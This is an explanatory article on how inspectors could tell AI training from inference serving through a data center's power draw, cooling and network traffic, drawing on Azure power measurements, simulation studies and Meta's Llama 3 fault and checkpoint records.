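# Telling AI training from inference serving by a data center's power, heat and network traffic

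## What an inspector wants to know and where the signals can be measured

Data centers use AI chips mainly for training and inference serving. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference serving runs a finished model to answer requests as they arrive. Both mostly multiply large matrices on similar chips, so an inspector can tell little about which is happening by counting the chips in a building. But a large training run uses thousands of chips in sync on one job that can last for weeks, while a serving operation runs many independent copies of a model, and its load follows user demand. These differences affect the site's electricity use, heat and network traffic, all of which an inspector can measure from outside the chips.

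Inspectors might need to tell training from inference because several proposed agreements would restrict large training runs and leave serving alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using existing models. Under their plan, chip monitoring "starts with discerning" inference from training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals of this kind. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and four for measurement outside the chip, though Aaron Scher co-wrote two of those four.

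To check a limit set in FLOP, an inspector must establish whether training took place and how much. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an Nvidia H100 in training, would need about 700,000 hours to reach 10^24. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would take about a month, and one of 10,000 about three days. The smaller cluster would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in about seven hours.

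### What the chips do in training and in serving

Training repeats one cycle, the step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compute the loss, a number that measures how far its predictions were off. The backward pass then works back through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved. Chips that worked on different examples next combine their gradients, usually through an all-reduce, an operation in which many chips sum their values and each receives the result. Last comes the optimizer update, which changes the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the cycle in two lines, given here in slightly simplified notation:

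g(i) = ∇L(W(i), X(i))

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here X(i) is the batch at step i, W(i) the weights, L the loss, g(i) the gradient and u the update rule. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so every chip must wait for the slowest one, and the whole cluster speeds up and slows down together. Power is high during the forward and backward passes and lower during synchronization.

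The cycle often repeats about once a second, but this rate, called the iteration cadence, depends on the model, the batch size and the hardware. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second in their simulations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Some training software overlaps synchronization with computation, which should make the dip in power shallower.

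A served request has two phases. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading from that cache at every step. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws more power, while in decode they spend much of the time waiting for memory. Serving software handles many requests at once through continuous batching, which admits new requests and releases finished ones at every decode step. Because this keeps changing the mix of work, Kimpson and colleagues model decode as noise with no steady rhythm, an assumption about the software's behavior that they did not check against a measured facility. Serving involves no backward pass and no gradients, but prefill closely resembles training's forward pass, so a service with long prompts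 and short answers should look more like training than a chatbot does.

Both training and inference need many chips for large models, and engineers divide the work among them in four ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on successive chips. Expert parallelism spreads a model's expert sub-networks over different chips, and each token uses only a few of these experts. It relies on the all-to-all, an operation in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.

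Training and serving both use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, but separate copies of the model must exchange gradients during training, while serving copies, or replicas, don't need to communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference in traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 chips per copy. At two bytes per weight, the gradients total about 810 GB, and sending them once every 6.2 seconds takes 131 GB a second in each direction. When serving, the same 128 chips could take in text tokens at about 85 KB a second, some 1.5 million times less. If a developer compressed the gradients a hundredfold and exchanged them a hundred times less often, which Scher and Thiergart think is likely to be possible, training would still need 13.1 MB a second, about 150 times the serving figure. These figures are calculated from published throughput, not measured on a network, and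 they apply to text. Images and video would increase serving traffic, and pipeline parallelism between groups of chips moves much less data than gradient exchange.

### Where an inspector can measure

Chips report their own power, utilization and memory use through software. This on-chip telemetry is detailed, but the operator controls the machines that produce it. An off-chip sensor, such as a power meter, current probe or network tap, takes readings without relying on the operator's hardware or software. The table lists places to put one, from the chip outward.

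| Measuring point | What it registers | How fast | Entry to the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU supply cable | Current into one chip | Hundreds of thousands of readings a second or more | Yes, and into each server |
| Rack feed | Combined power of the servers in a rack | About 10 readings a second | Yes |
| Facility meter | Power of the whole site, cooling included | About 10 readings a second | Not if it sits on the incoming supply |
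| Internal network tap | East-west traffic, between machines in the data center | As the data pass, often by random sample | Yes |
| External link | North-south traffic, to and from the outside world | As the data pass | Not if it sits where the cable leaves the site |
| Cooling plant | Heat removed from the halls | Minutes | Access to the site, often not to the halls |
| Satellite | Buildings, cooling equipment, surface temperature | Hours to days between images | No |

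Measuring closer to the chip gives more detail but requires many more sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from the power draw of one Nvidia H200. Baker and colleagues point out that to do the same across a country's data centers, an inspectorate might have to produce and install millions of devices. Measuring a whole site's power takes only a few standard electricity meters, but their readings also include the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling. The inspector has to estimate and subtract that share, which adds error.

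Synchronization partly makes up for the loss of detail. When the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, the swings add up, whereas the fluctuations of independent replicas partly cancel. A hundred similar replicas together fluctuate only about ten times as much as one. This is why a slow meter at the edge of the site can detect training at all, and in simulation Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with one. The meter measures only the electricity that passes through it, so inspectors would have to enter the site at least once to rule out hidden cables and unmetered generators.

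An inspector can distinguish gradients from tokens most directly by tapping the network, but the most informative traffic is the hardest to reach. The links between neighboring chips are often inside the same package as the chips or use proprietary hardware, so manufacturers would have to redesign that equipment before an inspector could tap all of them. Links between servers or racks are easier to tap but carry less of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, either kind of tap can measure only its volume and timing unless the operator shares the key. An inspector can also compare traffic on the data center's external link with what a public service would generate, but a low volume does not prove training, because the company may be serving its own staff or software on the same premises.

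Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, so measurements at the cooling plant give a second, independent estimate of average power. Baker and colleagues suggest using them to check the power meters. Water and air warm up too slowly to show power swings that repeat once a second. Satellite observations are slower still and are mainly useful for finding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may fail for smaller ones, and that cooling equipment is the feature that identifies a data center. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images would even distinguish AI data centers from others.

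### Two early assessments

Before the tests of 2026, researchers on verification doubted that outside measurements could distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart considered classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort workloads, and judged that those based on high-level measures such as power draw "will likely not be robust" between rival states. One reason is that an inspector would build the classifier from workloads on the inspector's own chips and then apply it to a foreign data center with different models and software, and perhaps different chips, where the learned patterns may no longer hold. The other reason is that a state would have the resources to disguise its training.

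They rated possible signals by feasibility. Power draw and chip utilization received "Medium". The number of chips in a workload received "Low", although it seems the most obvious sign of a large training run. A job on 10,000 chips stands out at a cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers, but a government may be behind every job in its data centers, and then an inspector can learn little from where one job ends and another begins. Restricting the bandwidth between groups of chips received "High" because it makes large training runs impractical rather than detecting them.

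They propose compensating for the weakness of classifiers by giving inspectors temporary access to code. An inspector confirms that a permitted workload is running, records its power and traffic as a baseline, and afterwards looks only for departures from it. Because the baseline comes from the chips under inspection, it doesn't have to transfer from other hardware. The drawback is that a foreign inspector sees sensitive code, and sees it again whenever the workload changes substantially. Kimpson (2026) has since tried the idea on a single H200, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

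Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about off-chip sensors and less interested in classification. They count network taps and analog sensors (devices that measure physical quantities such as power and temperature) as two of six possible layers of verification. Inspectors could fit both to existing chips and design them for security from the start. Such devices lack precision because they infer a chip's activity from outside, so Baker and colleagues recommend them where a small fraction of undeclared computing would do little harm.

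The use they have in mind is compute accounting. The operator declares its workloads, the inspector checks the declarations separately, and the meters show whether the declared work fills the time that the chips were active. In the simplest version,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, ran for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours in total. If the operator declares 7.2 × 10^23 operations and the inspector assumes 40% utilization, the declared work accounts for 500,000 chip-hours. The remaining 220,000 would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But if the operator's software was less efficient and achieved only 30%, the same work took 667,000 chip-hours and most of the gap disappears. This uncertainty matters because Baker and colleagues report utilization from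 below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

They list workload classification only as a supplementary method and call it "too coarse-grained" to complete any of their verification goals, which include establishing what models, data and code an operator used. A coarse answer may be enough for an agreement that only needs to separate large training runs from serving. Their objection therefore matters less here than Scher and Thiergart's doubts about whether the coarse answer would be correct.

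### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector's detection rate is the share of training cases that it flags as training. Its false-alarm rate is the share it wrongly flags among cases without the training being sought. The chance that a particular alarm is genuine depends on both rates and on how common training is.

Suppose an inspector divides five weeks of readings into 10,000 five-minute windows, and the operator trained in 100 of them. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 95 of the training windows and 99 of the 9,900 others, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. Yet it classifies 98.96% of the windows correctly, just below the 99% that a detector would reach by never raising an alarm. An inspector therefore cannot apply an accuracy figure from a laboratory test, where training is common, to a site where it is rare.

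Most detectors produce a score, and the inspector chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more training. Kimpson and colleagues therefore fix the false-alarm rate at 1% of five-minute windows and then report how much training they detect. Even 1% means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. An inspector can wait until several windows close together are flagged, as Kimpson and colleagues do by requiring three out of five consecutive windows. This helps when false alarms are scattered at random, but not when a permitted workload has a cycle like that of training, because it will trigger the detector repeatedly.

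Long training runs are easier to detect than short ones. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips spans more than 8,000 five-minute windows, so a detector could miss the run in most of them and still catch it in others. A run of 10^22 FLOP on the same number of chips spans only about 80 windows.

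## Power draw of training and serving in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's Azure cloud provided the first large comparison of power draw in production training and serving. Patel, Choukse and colleagues published it in a 2023 preprint, *POLCA*, and expanded it in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024). Operators reserve enough electricity for every server to run at its peak, and the team wanted to know whether the same supply could support more servers, not how to detect hidden training. They therefore express power as a share of provisioned power, the amount the operator has reserved.

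| Measured in production | Training | Interactive serving |
|---|---|---|
| Highest draw, as a share of provisioned power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest change within 40 seconds | not given | 11.8% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with short-term variation |

Training also drew more power on average, although Patel and colleagues do not publish the figure. A peak of 97% leaves a training cluster about 3% of spare capacity. In the introduction to their 2023 preprint, they gave the spare capacity as about 10%, which does not match the preprint's own table, but they corrected this in the later version.

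The readings came from row managers, devices that report the total power of a row of server racks every two seconds. They sit outside the servers, as an inspector's meter would, but the operator runs them. Patel and colleagues describe a row of 40 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. If the operator reserved each server's full rated 6.5 kilowatts, the row would have 260 kilowatts, so a jump of 37.5% would be about 98 kilowatts and a jump of 9% about 23. They don't say how many rows they measured or how large the training cluster was, and they normalized the production figures for confidentiality.

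With one reading every two seconds, the row managers could only resolve training steps of four seconds or more, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to show the cycle's true rate. Some steps are that long. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. With shorter steps, a row manager catches the high and low points only by chance or averages away part of the swing, so 37.5% may understate the true range. That figure is also a maximum, and although Patel and colleagues connect it with the training cycle, a large job starting or stopping could cause a similar jump.

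### Pauses in training and phases in serving

To find the causes, Patel and colleagues ran open models on two servers with eight A100s each and recorded the chips' own telemetry ten times a second. They had too few chips for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, so they measured fine-tuning, which is shorter further training of an existing model. They fine-tuned each model for at least five minutes and 100 steps.

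Each training step of RoBERTa, a small language model with 355 million weights, took about one second. Power dipped slightly halfway through the step, between the forward and backward passes, and more deeply at the end, when all eight chips synchronized. In that second dip, power fell to 75% of the chips' rated power for RoBERTa, 50% for GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), and 20%, their idle draw, for Flan-T5 (11 billion). The swing an inspector would look for can therefore range from a quarter to four-fifths of a chip's rated power, depending on the model and the training software.

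For serving, the team sent a constant stream of requests to models of up to 176 billion weights. Power spiked at the start of each request, during prefill, usually for less than a second and often above the chip's rated power. It then stayed lower and fairly stable during decode, which lasted longer. Longer prompts raised the spike, while longer answers only extended the stable period.

Memory speed limits decode because the chip must read all the weights again for each new token of an answer, whereas in prefill it applies each weight it reads to the whole prompt. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists an H100 as performing up to 989 trillion operations a second and reading up to 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, or about 295 operations per byte read. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition for every weight, which is one operation per byte if weights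 are stored in two bytes. The chip therefore needs to process about 295 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is more than enough, but decode for 32 users processes only 32 tokens per step and so uses at most 11% of the units' capacity.

Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which removes the alternation from each chip's power draw. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes decode power as flat because memory speed limits the work, and argues that this is not unique to Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. A group that runs only prefill should draw high power continuously if it has enough requests. Its power draw would then be close to that of training in level, but not in how it varies over time.

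### Why the swings add up in one case and cancel in the other

Training and serving reach similar peak power on a single server. Patel and colleagues found a large difference only across whole clusters. They explain that chips in a training job pause together, while in serving, one replica's prefill spike coincides with another's decode.

Suppose there are N units, each with average power p and a typical fluctuation s (the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent units to 1 for perfectly synchronized ones. The fluctuation of the total, relative to its average, is then

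(s/p) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With perfect synchronization, the square root equals 1, and a 30% swing on each chip produces a 30% swing in total power, however many chips there are. With full independence, the expression simplifies to (s/p)/√N. If each replica's power fluctuates by 20%, the total then fluctuates by about 0.6% for 1,000 replicas and about 3% for a row of 40.

Real replicas are slightly correlated, and even a small correlation makes their total power fluctuate much more. If ρ is 0.01, the 1,000 replicas together fluctuate by 2.1% instead of 0.6%, and adding more replicas can never bring the figure below 2%. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) treats this correlation as the central problem in modelling a serving site, because chips shift among prefill, decode and idle, and the site's power demand depends on how far those shifts coincide. Replicas of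 one service also share the same users, so a midday rise in user demand affects nearly all of them and doesn't average out.

The calculation also has limits for training, where the power swing is a strong signal only if one job draws a large share of the metered power. Other equipment dilutes the swing. In Azure's production servers, the chips accounted for about 60% of the power, so a 30% swing in the chips' power would be 18% of the server's draw if everything else held steady. Separate training jobs also aren't synchronized, so their swings partly cancel. A hundred equal jobs, each with a 30% swing, would together fluctuate by only about 3%, much like a fleet of serving replicas.

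Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tested the synchronized case on newer hardware, a supercomputer at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratory of the Rockies that has 156 servers with four H100s each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, and used built-in sensors to read the power of the H100s and ordinary processors every 0.1 seconds. The standard deviation of power grew in proportion to the number of servers, so it rose about eightfold from 2 servers to 16. If the servers' power had varied independently, it would have risen less than threefold.

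This supports the argument for up to 64 chips, but the standard deviation covers each whole session, including a start-up period of about three minutes and pauses to evaluate the model. The servers also started up and paused together, so the standard deviation does not isolate the power swing within a training step.

### Busy chips, power and useful arithmetic

A chip's power can fall during training while its reported utilization stays high. Nvidia's monitoring software counts a chip as utilized whenever it is running any program. A chip that is exchanging gradients, or waiting inside a communication routine for slower chips to catch up, therefore usually counts as fully utilized even as its power falls. The findings above can thus be consistent with a common description of training. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (2024), for instance, states that training needs "sustained high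 GPU utilization" for days, weeks or months.

Patel and colleagues measured how power correlated with utilization and with the activity of the units that multiply matrices when they served BLOOM, the largest of their models. During prefill, power had almost no correlation with utilization (−0.07) but a strong one with the activity of the matrix units (0.84). During decode, power correlated only weakly with the activity of those units (0.14) and somewhat better with utilization (0.44).

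Power also does not measure useful arithmetic, meaning the operations that the model's calculations require. Wang and colleagues recorded 405 serving runs on servers with A100, H100 and H200 chips. Raising the number of requests in progress from 1 to 256 cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the model and chip. The same power draw can therefore correspond to very different amounts of work. Once the chips reached their power limit, additional requests only made users wait longer.

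Energy follows arithmetic more closely in training. Across 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on four chips, Wang and colleagues found that the energy per token takes the form

energy per token ≈ c₁N + c₂S + c₃/(A × B × S)

where N is the number of weights in use, S the length of the text sequences, B the number of sequences a chip processes at once and A the number of such batches before each update. The last term is a fixed cost per step, which larger batches spread over more tokens. The formula predicted settings that they had left out of the fit well. An inspector could use a relation like this to estimate how much computation a known training run performed, but would first have to find the three constants for that hardware, software and type of model.

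"Utilization" can also mean the share of servers that have a job. Vercellino and colleagues use it this way in a simulation that scales their measurements up to whole facilities. A simulated 10-megawatt site for fine-tuning and image-model training never drew more than 7.34 megawatts (73% of its capacity), even with every server occupied. A 1-megawatt serving site peaked at 0.80 megawatts (80%). Relative to capacity, serving therefore had the higher peak in the simulation, whereas training had the higher peak in Azure.

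The difference probably comes from the training jobs. The fine-tuning benchmark gave each chip one example at a time and kept moving data to and from the ordinary processors' memory, both of which leave chips idle some of the time. Efficient training draws more power, but not always the full rated amount. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Latif and colleagues in which an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated 10.2. An inspector who finds a site drawing 75% or 80% of its rated power can therefore tell that the chips are busy, but learns little about whether they are training models or serving them.

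### Steadiness over seconds, hours and weeks

In Azure's measurements, the power draw of a large cluster changed within a few seconds by up to 37.5% of provisioned power during training, but by at most 9% during serving. At this timescale, the common summary that training is steady and serving is variable is backwards.

How much a single server's power fluctuates during serving depends on the traffic. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of requests changed the shape of serving power more than any other factor. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips dropped to idle between them. The range of their power widened from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts, and the steepest changes became about twenty times steeper. A lightly used serving machine can therefore fluctuate more than one training RoBERTa. The data may understate this, because they measured serving with a sensor reading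 that smooths out peaks shorter than a second and fine-tuning with one that does not.

A training run's power can also vary over minutes as the run is interrupted. When Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. It varied especially when the job paused training to generate test images, which is a form of inference. The language model's evaluations took much less computation, and its power varied less.

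The familiar rule that training draws steady power while serving varies over the day starts to hold when readings are averaged over several minutes. A one-second training cycle repeats 300 times in a five-minute window and disappears from the average, so the load of a large run looks nearly constant. Interactive serving keeps its daily cycle. Patel and colleagues observed this cycle in Azure, and their record from the serving cluster covers six weeks, from 21 June to 2 August 2023. An inspector can separate the two time scales with a single meter by taking five-minute averages, subtracting them from the original readings and examining the remainder.

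A site that runs many short training jobs is another exception to the rule, because people start those jobs during their working day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a training site and a serving site for a year in one-minute steps. They used job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, for the training site and request patterns that Microsoft had published for the serving site. Requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., while training jobs rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. The ratio of the year's highest power to its average was almost the same for the two sites, except when both were mostly empty.

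| Average share of servers in use | Training site, peak ÷ average | Serving site, peak ÷ average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

These results are modelled, and their one-minute steps are too long to capture the fast power swings of training. They show that variability over hours reflects how people use a site at least as much as the kind of computing it does. An inspector who took a daily cycle as proof of serving would misclassify a research cluster full of small experiments. The mistake might be harmless for a treaty that limits only large runs, since the cluster's jobs may all be small.

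The simulated serving site drew more power on weekdays than at weekends. The simulated training site also had a weekly rhythm, with peaks on Thursday and Saturday evenings, but this may reflect one laboratory's habits more than training in general. Nothing ties a single large run to the working week, so its average power should stay about the same until it fails, finishes or changes size. The evidence for this is weaker than for the daily cycle, because the longest training sessions that Vercellino and colleagues measured lasted hours, and Patel and colleagues publish no record of a training run over weeks.

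### Saturated serving and batch inference

A serving site's power follows a daily cycle only if the site has spare capacity at night, because the busiest serving machines draw some of the steadiest power. Vercellino and colleagues served Llama 3 70B at steady request rates for three minutes at a time to measure how soon a server reaches capacity. At 25 requests a second, one server drew close to 2.8 kilowatts, apart from some sudden drops. In longer-established benchmarks with up to 1,000 requests a second, the average leveled off at about 2.9 kilowatts. Wang and colleagues saw the same flattening, with power changing fastest at intermediate loads and most slowly when long prompts held a chip at its limit.

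In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, the daily cycle in power draw faded when the serving site used 80% of its servers on average, but the site then failed to answer about 15% of requests within the time allowed. The operator of an interactive service, whose users expect quick answers, will normally keep spare capacity, so the site's power draw will dip at night.

Offline batch inference has no such users. The operator submits a large collection of prompts, such as a document archive to summarize or label, and the software processes them in whatever order keeps the chips busiest. In the offline tests by Vercellino and colleagues, power rose almost at once and leveled off at 2.8 kilowatts per server beyond about 325 prompts. Each test ran for 10 to 85 seconds on one server, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that an operator with a long enough queue could hold that level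 day and night. Over hours and weeks, the site's power draw would look like that of one large training run. An operator could get the same effect by filling the quiet hours of an interactive service with batch work.

Training's fast, synchronized power swings should still distinguish it from inference, but batch inference can also produce a rhythm. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, all with answers of similar length. The requests started together, finished at about the same time and were replaced together, so power rose and fell at regular intervals of about the time one request takes. If every answer were 100 tokens long and each decode step took 10 milliseconds, the interval would be about a second, the same as for many training steps. Kimpson and colleagues' assumption that decode has no steady rhythm is therefore more plausible for a public service, where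 requests arrive at random and answers differ in length, than for a batch job that attaches a short label to each of a million documents.

At a facility meter these rhythms would mostly cancel, because the replicas are not synchronized. They would add up if a scheduler started a batch on every server at once and waited for all of them to finish before starting the next. With batches as long as those in the offline tests, the site's power would then rise and fall every 10 to 85 seconds, a range that overlaps with the slower training swings. Neither team measured a fleet run this way.

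Training can also resemble inference when its power draw swings less. Power draw during RoBERTa training never fell below 75% of the chips' rating. Operators of the largest clusters also have reasons to flatten the swings, since rapid ones strain the electricity supply. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025) describes this as a problem that Microsoft had to solve for its supercomputers. A site's meter could show a high, steady load for either a smoothed training run or a well-filled batch queue.

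## Faults, checkpoints and restarts in Meta's Llama 3 training run

In a large training run, one broken chip, cable or server halts all the rest, so over days and weeks the whole run stops and restarts, which a well-filled batch queue does not do. Meta published a detailed record of this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers the pretraining of its 405-billion-weight model on up to 16,384 H100s.

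### Interruptions over 54 days

During a 54-day window, the training job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned stops by Meta's operators or maintenance software, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data, and the other 419 were unexpected. On average, an unexpected interruption came every 3.1 hours, and an interruption of either kind every 2.8 hours. The window covered only part of the run. At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta reports for each chip, the cluster would have completed roughly three-quarters of the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in those 54 days.

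| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

Meta attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems and about 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware problems of all kinds. Both figures are lower than its own counts imply, at least partly because its table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, when they caused 148 of the 419, or 35.3%.

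The cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training despite 466 interruptions. The interruptions therefore took up less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes each on average, including any work the chips had to repeat. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work by staff. Between interruptions, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat, so even a single large run has a faint daily cycle.

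### One fault as seen from outside

Meta's description of the run and later measurements by other teams are enough to reconstruct a typical fault, although Meta did not publish a power record of the run.

If one chip's memory fails in the middle of a step, the chips that need its results wait for data that never arrive. Within seconds the whole job is waiting, and traffic between servers collapses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that treats this collapse as an alarm and starts a diagnosis if traffic stays at zero for ten minutes. Power also falls but, as in the synchronization pauses that Patel and colleagues measured, it may not fall to the idle level.

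The job stays in this state until its software detects the fault. At ByteDance, a fault that produces an error message takes about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A job that hangs without an error message can wait 30 or 60 minutes for a timeout if nothing else detects the hang.

The software then ends the job, and the chips drop to idle. It replaces the faulty server, restarts the training program on every chip, reopens the network connections and loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives times for these stages at Meta. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes if the whole job had to go back to the scheduler. Opening the connections took 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000. These times depend heavily on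 the software, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 chips.

The first step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. After that, power returns to its previous level across the whole cluster. The chips first repeat the work lost since the last checkpoint, which looks the same from outside as new training.

Meta reports power swings "on the order of tens of megawatts" when all the chips wait for a checkpoint or for synchronization, or when a whole job starts or stops. For Llama 3, a swing that large would require almost the entire load to switch on or off, as it does in a crash. The 16,384 chips are rated at 11.5 megawatts combined, and 2,048 complete servers at 10.2 kilowatts each would draw about 21 megawatts. Meta also mentions "tens of thousands" of chips, so the remark may partly describe larger clusters. Larger sites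 can have larger swings. According to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, warns that a large training site's demand could plunge by 300 megawatts in moments.

### The same fault in a serving fleet

Serving clusters use the same chips and network equipment as training clusters, and *LUMEN* (2026) points out that they suffer the same hardware failures. A serving fleet of 16,384 chips should therefore have roughly as many hardware faults a day as the Llama 3 training run did. But each fault stops only one replica of the model, and the others keep answering requests while it reloads.

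If each replica uses 128 chips, the fleet has 128 replicas, and losing one removes 0.8% of its capacity. Power falls by less than that, because the remaining replicas take over the lost one's requests. The fleet's power already varies by about 1.8% from moment to moment, given the 20% fluctuation per replica assumed earlier, so a facility meter wouldn't reveal the fault. Restarting a replica takes several minutes even under good conditions, but *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) notes that operators routinely keep spare chips to cover the gap. Some faults don't stop a replica at all. In a test of the software described in *TENT* (2026), which moves data between serving machines, throughput dipped for less than 50 milliseconds after a network card was disabled.

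Software faults may be an exception, because replicas usually run the same program and a bad update could stop many at once. *GhostServe* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 serious serving incidents in which about 60% of failures arose in the serving software. A fault that stopped many replicas could look like a training crash, but it would be an emergency for the company and should not recur several times a day.

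Grid faults also cause sudden drops in load. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that a fault on one transmission line on 22 July 2026 led many data centers in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power, which removed about 3,000 megawatts of demand from the grid. A meter on the incoming supply would record a collapse in load even though the computers kept running. An inspector can rule out such cases by checking the time of each drop against the grid operator's records.

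A grid fault may stop a training job. According to a NERC white paper that Eubanks (2025) submitted to Missouri's utility regulator in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, AI data centers commonly leave out battery backup for their computers and rely on checkpoints to resume work after a power cut.

### How large a checkpoint is and how often a job saves one

To resume training, a job needs more than the model's weights. The optimizer usually keeps three further numbers for each one: a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. At four bytes each, these add 12 bytes to the two bytes of the weight itself. Wan and colleagues likewise put the optimizer's memory at six times that of the weights. At 14 bytes per weight,

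405 × 10^9 × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB

or about 350 MB per chip if all 16,384 share it equally. This fits Meta's statement that each chip saved between 1 MB and 4 GB. Meta's storage system consisted of 7,500 servers that could sustain 2 TB a second and briefly reach 7, so it would take about 3 seconds to write the checkpoint at the sustained rate. According to Meta, these bursts saturated the storage network for short periods.

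An inspector with a tap on the links between the chips and the storage servers could look for such bursts. A serving replica reads its weights when it starts, about 810 GB for this model, but does not need to keep writing them back. Some serving systems, including *LUMEN* and *GhostServe*, regularly copy parts of the KV cache so that a request can survive a fault. But those copies grow with each request, whereas a training job saves the state of the whole model at one moment. The bursts are less useful for distinguishing training from scientific simulations, which also save checkpoints.

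The job's engineers must decide how often to save. Frequent saves waste time on pauses, while rare ones waste more work when a fault occurs. If T is the interval between saves, δ the pause for each save and M the mean time between faults, the share of time lost is approximately

δ/T + T/(2M)

because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The Young–Daly formula gives the interval that makes this loss smallest:

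T = √(2δM)

With a fault every 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds) and an assumed pause of 30 seconds, T is 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes, so the job would pause more than a hundred times a day. A meter that takes a reading every few seconds could detect each pause, even if it were too slow to distinguish individual training steps.

A 30-second pause for each save is probably too long for Llama 3. Pauses and repeated work would together take up 7.3% of the time, and since Meta lost less than 10% in all, its restarts would have to average five minutes or less. Only the time the chips are stopped counts as the pause, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that this can be just seconds, while most of the save runs in the background for several minutes. With a 3-second pause, the formula gives an interval of 4.3 minutes between saves.

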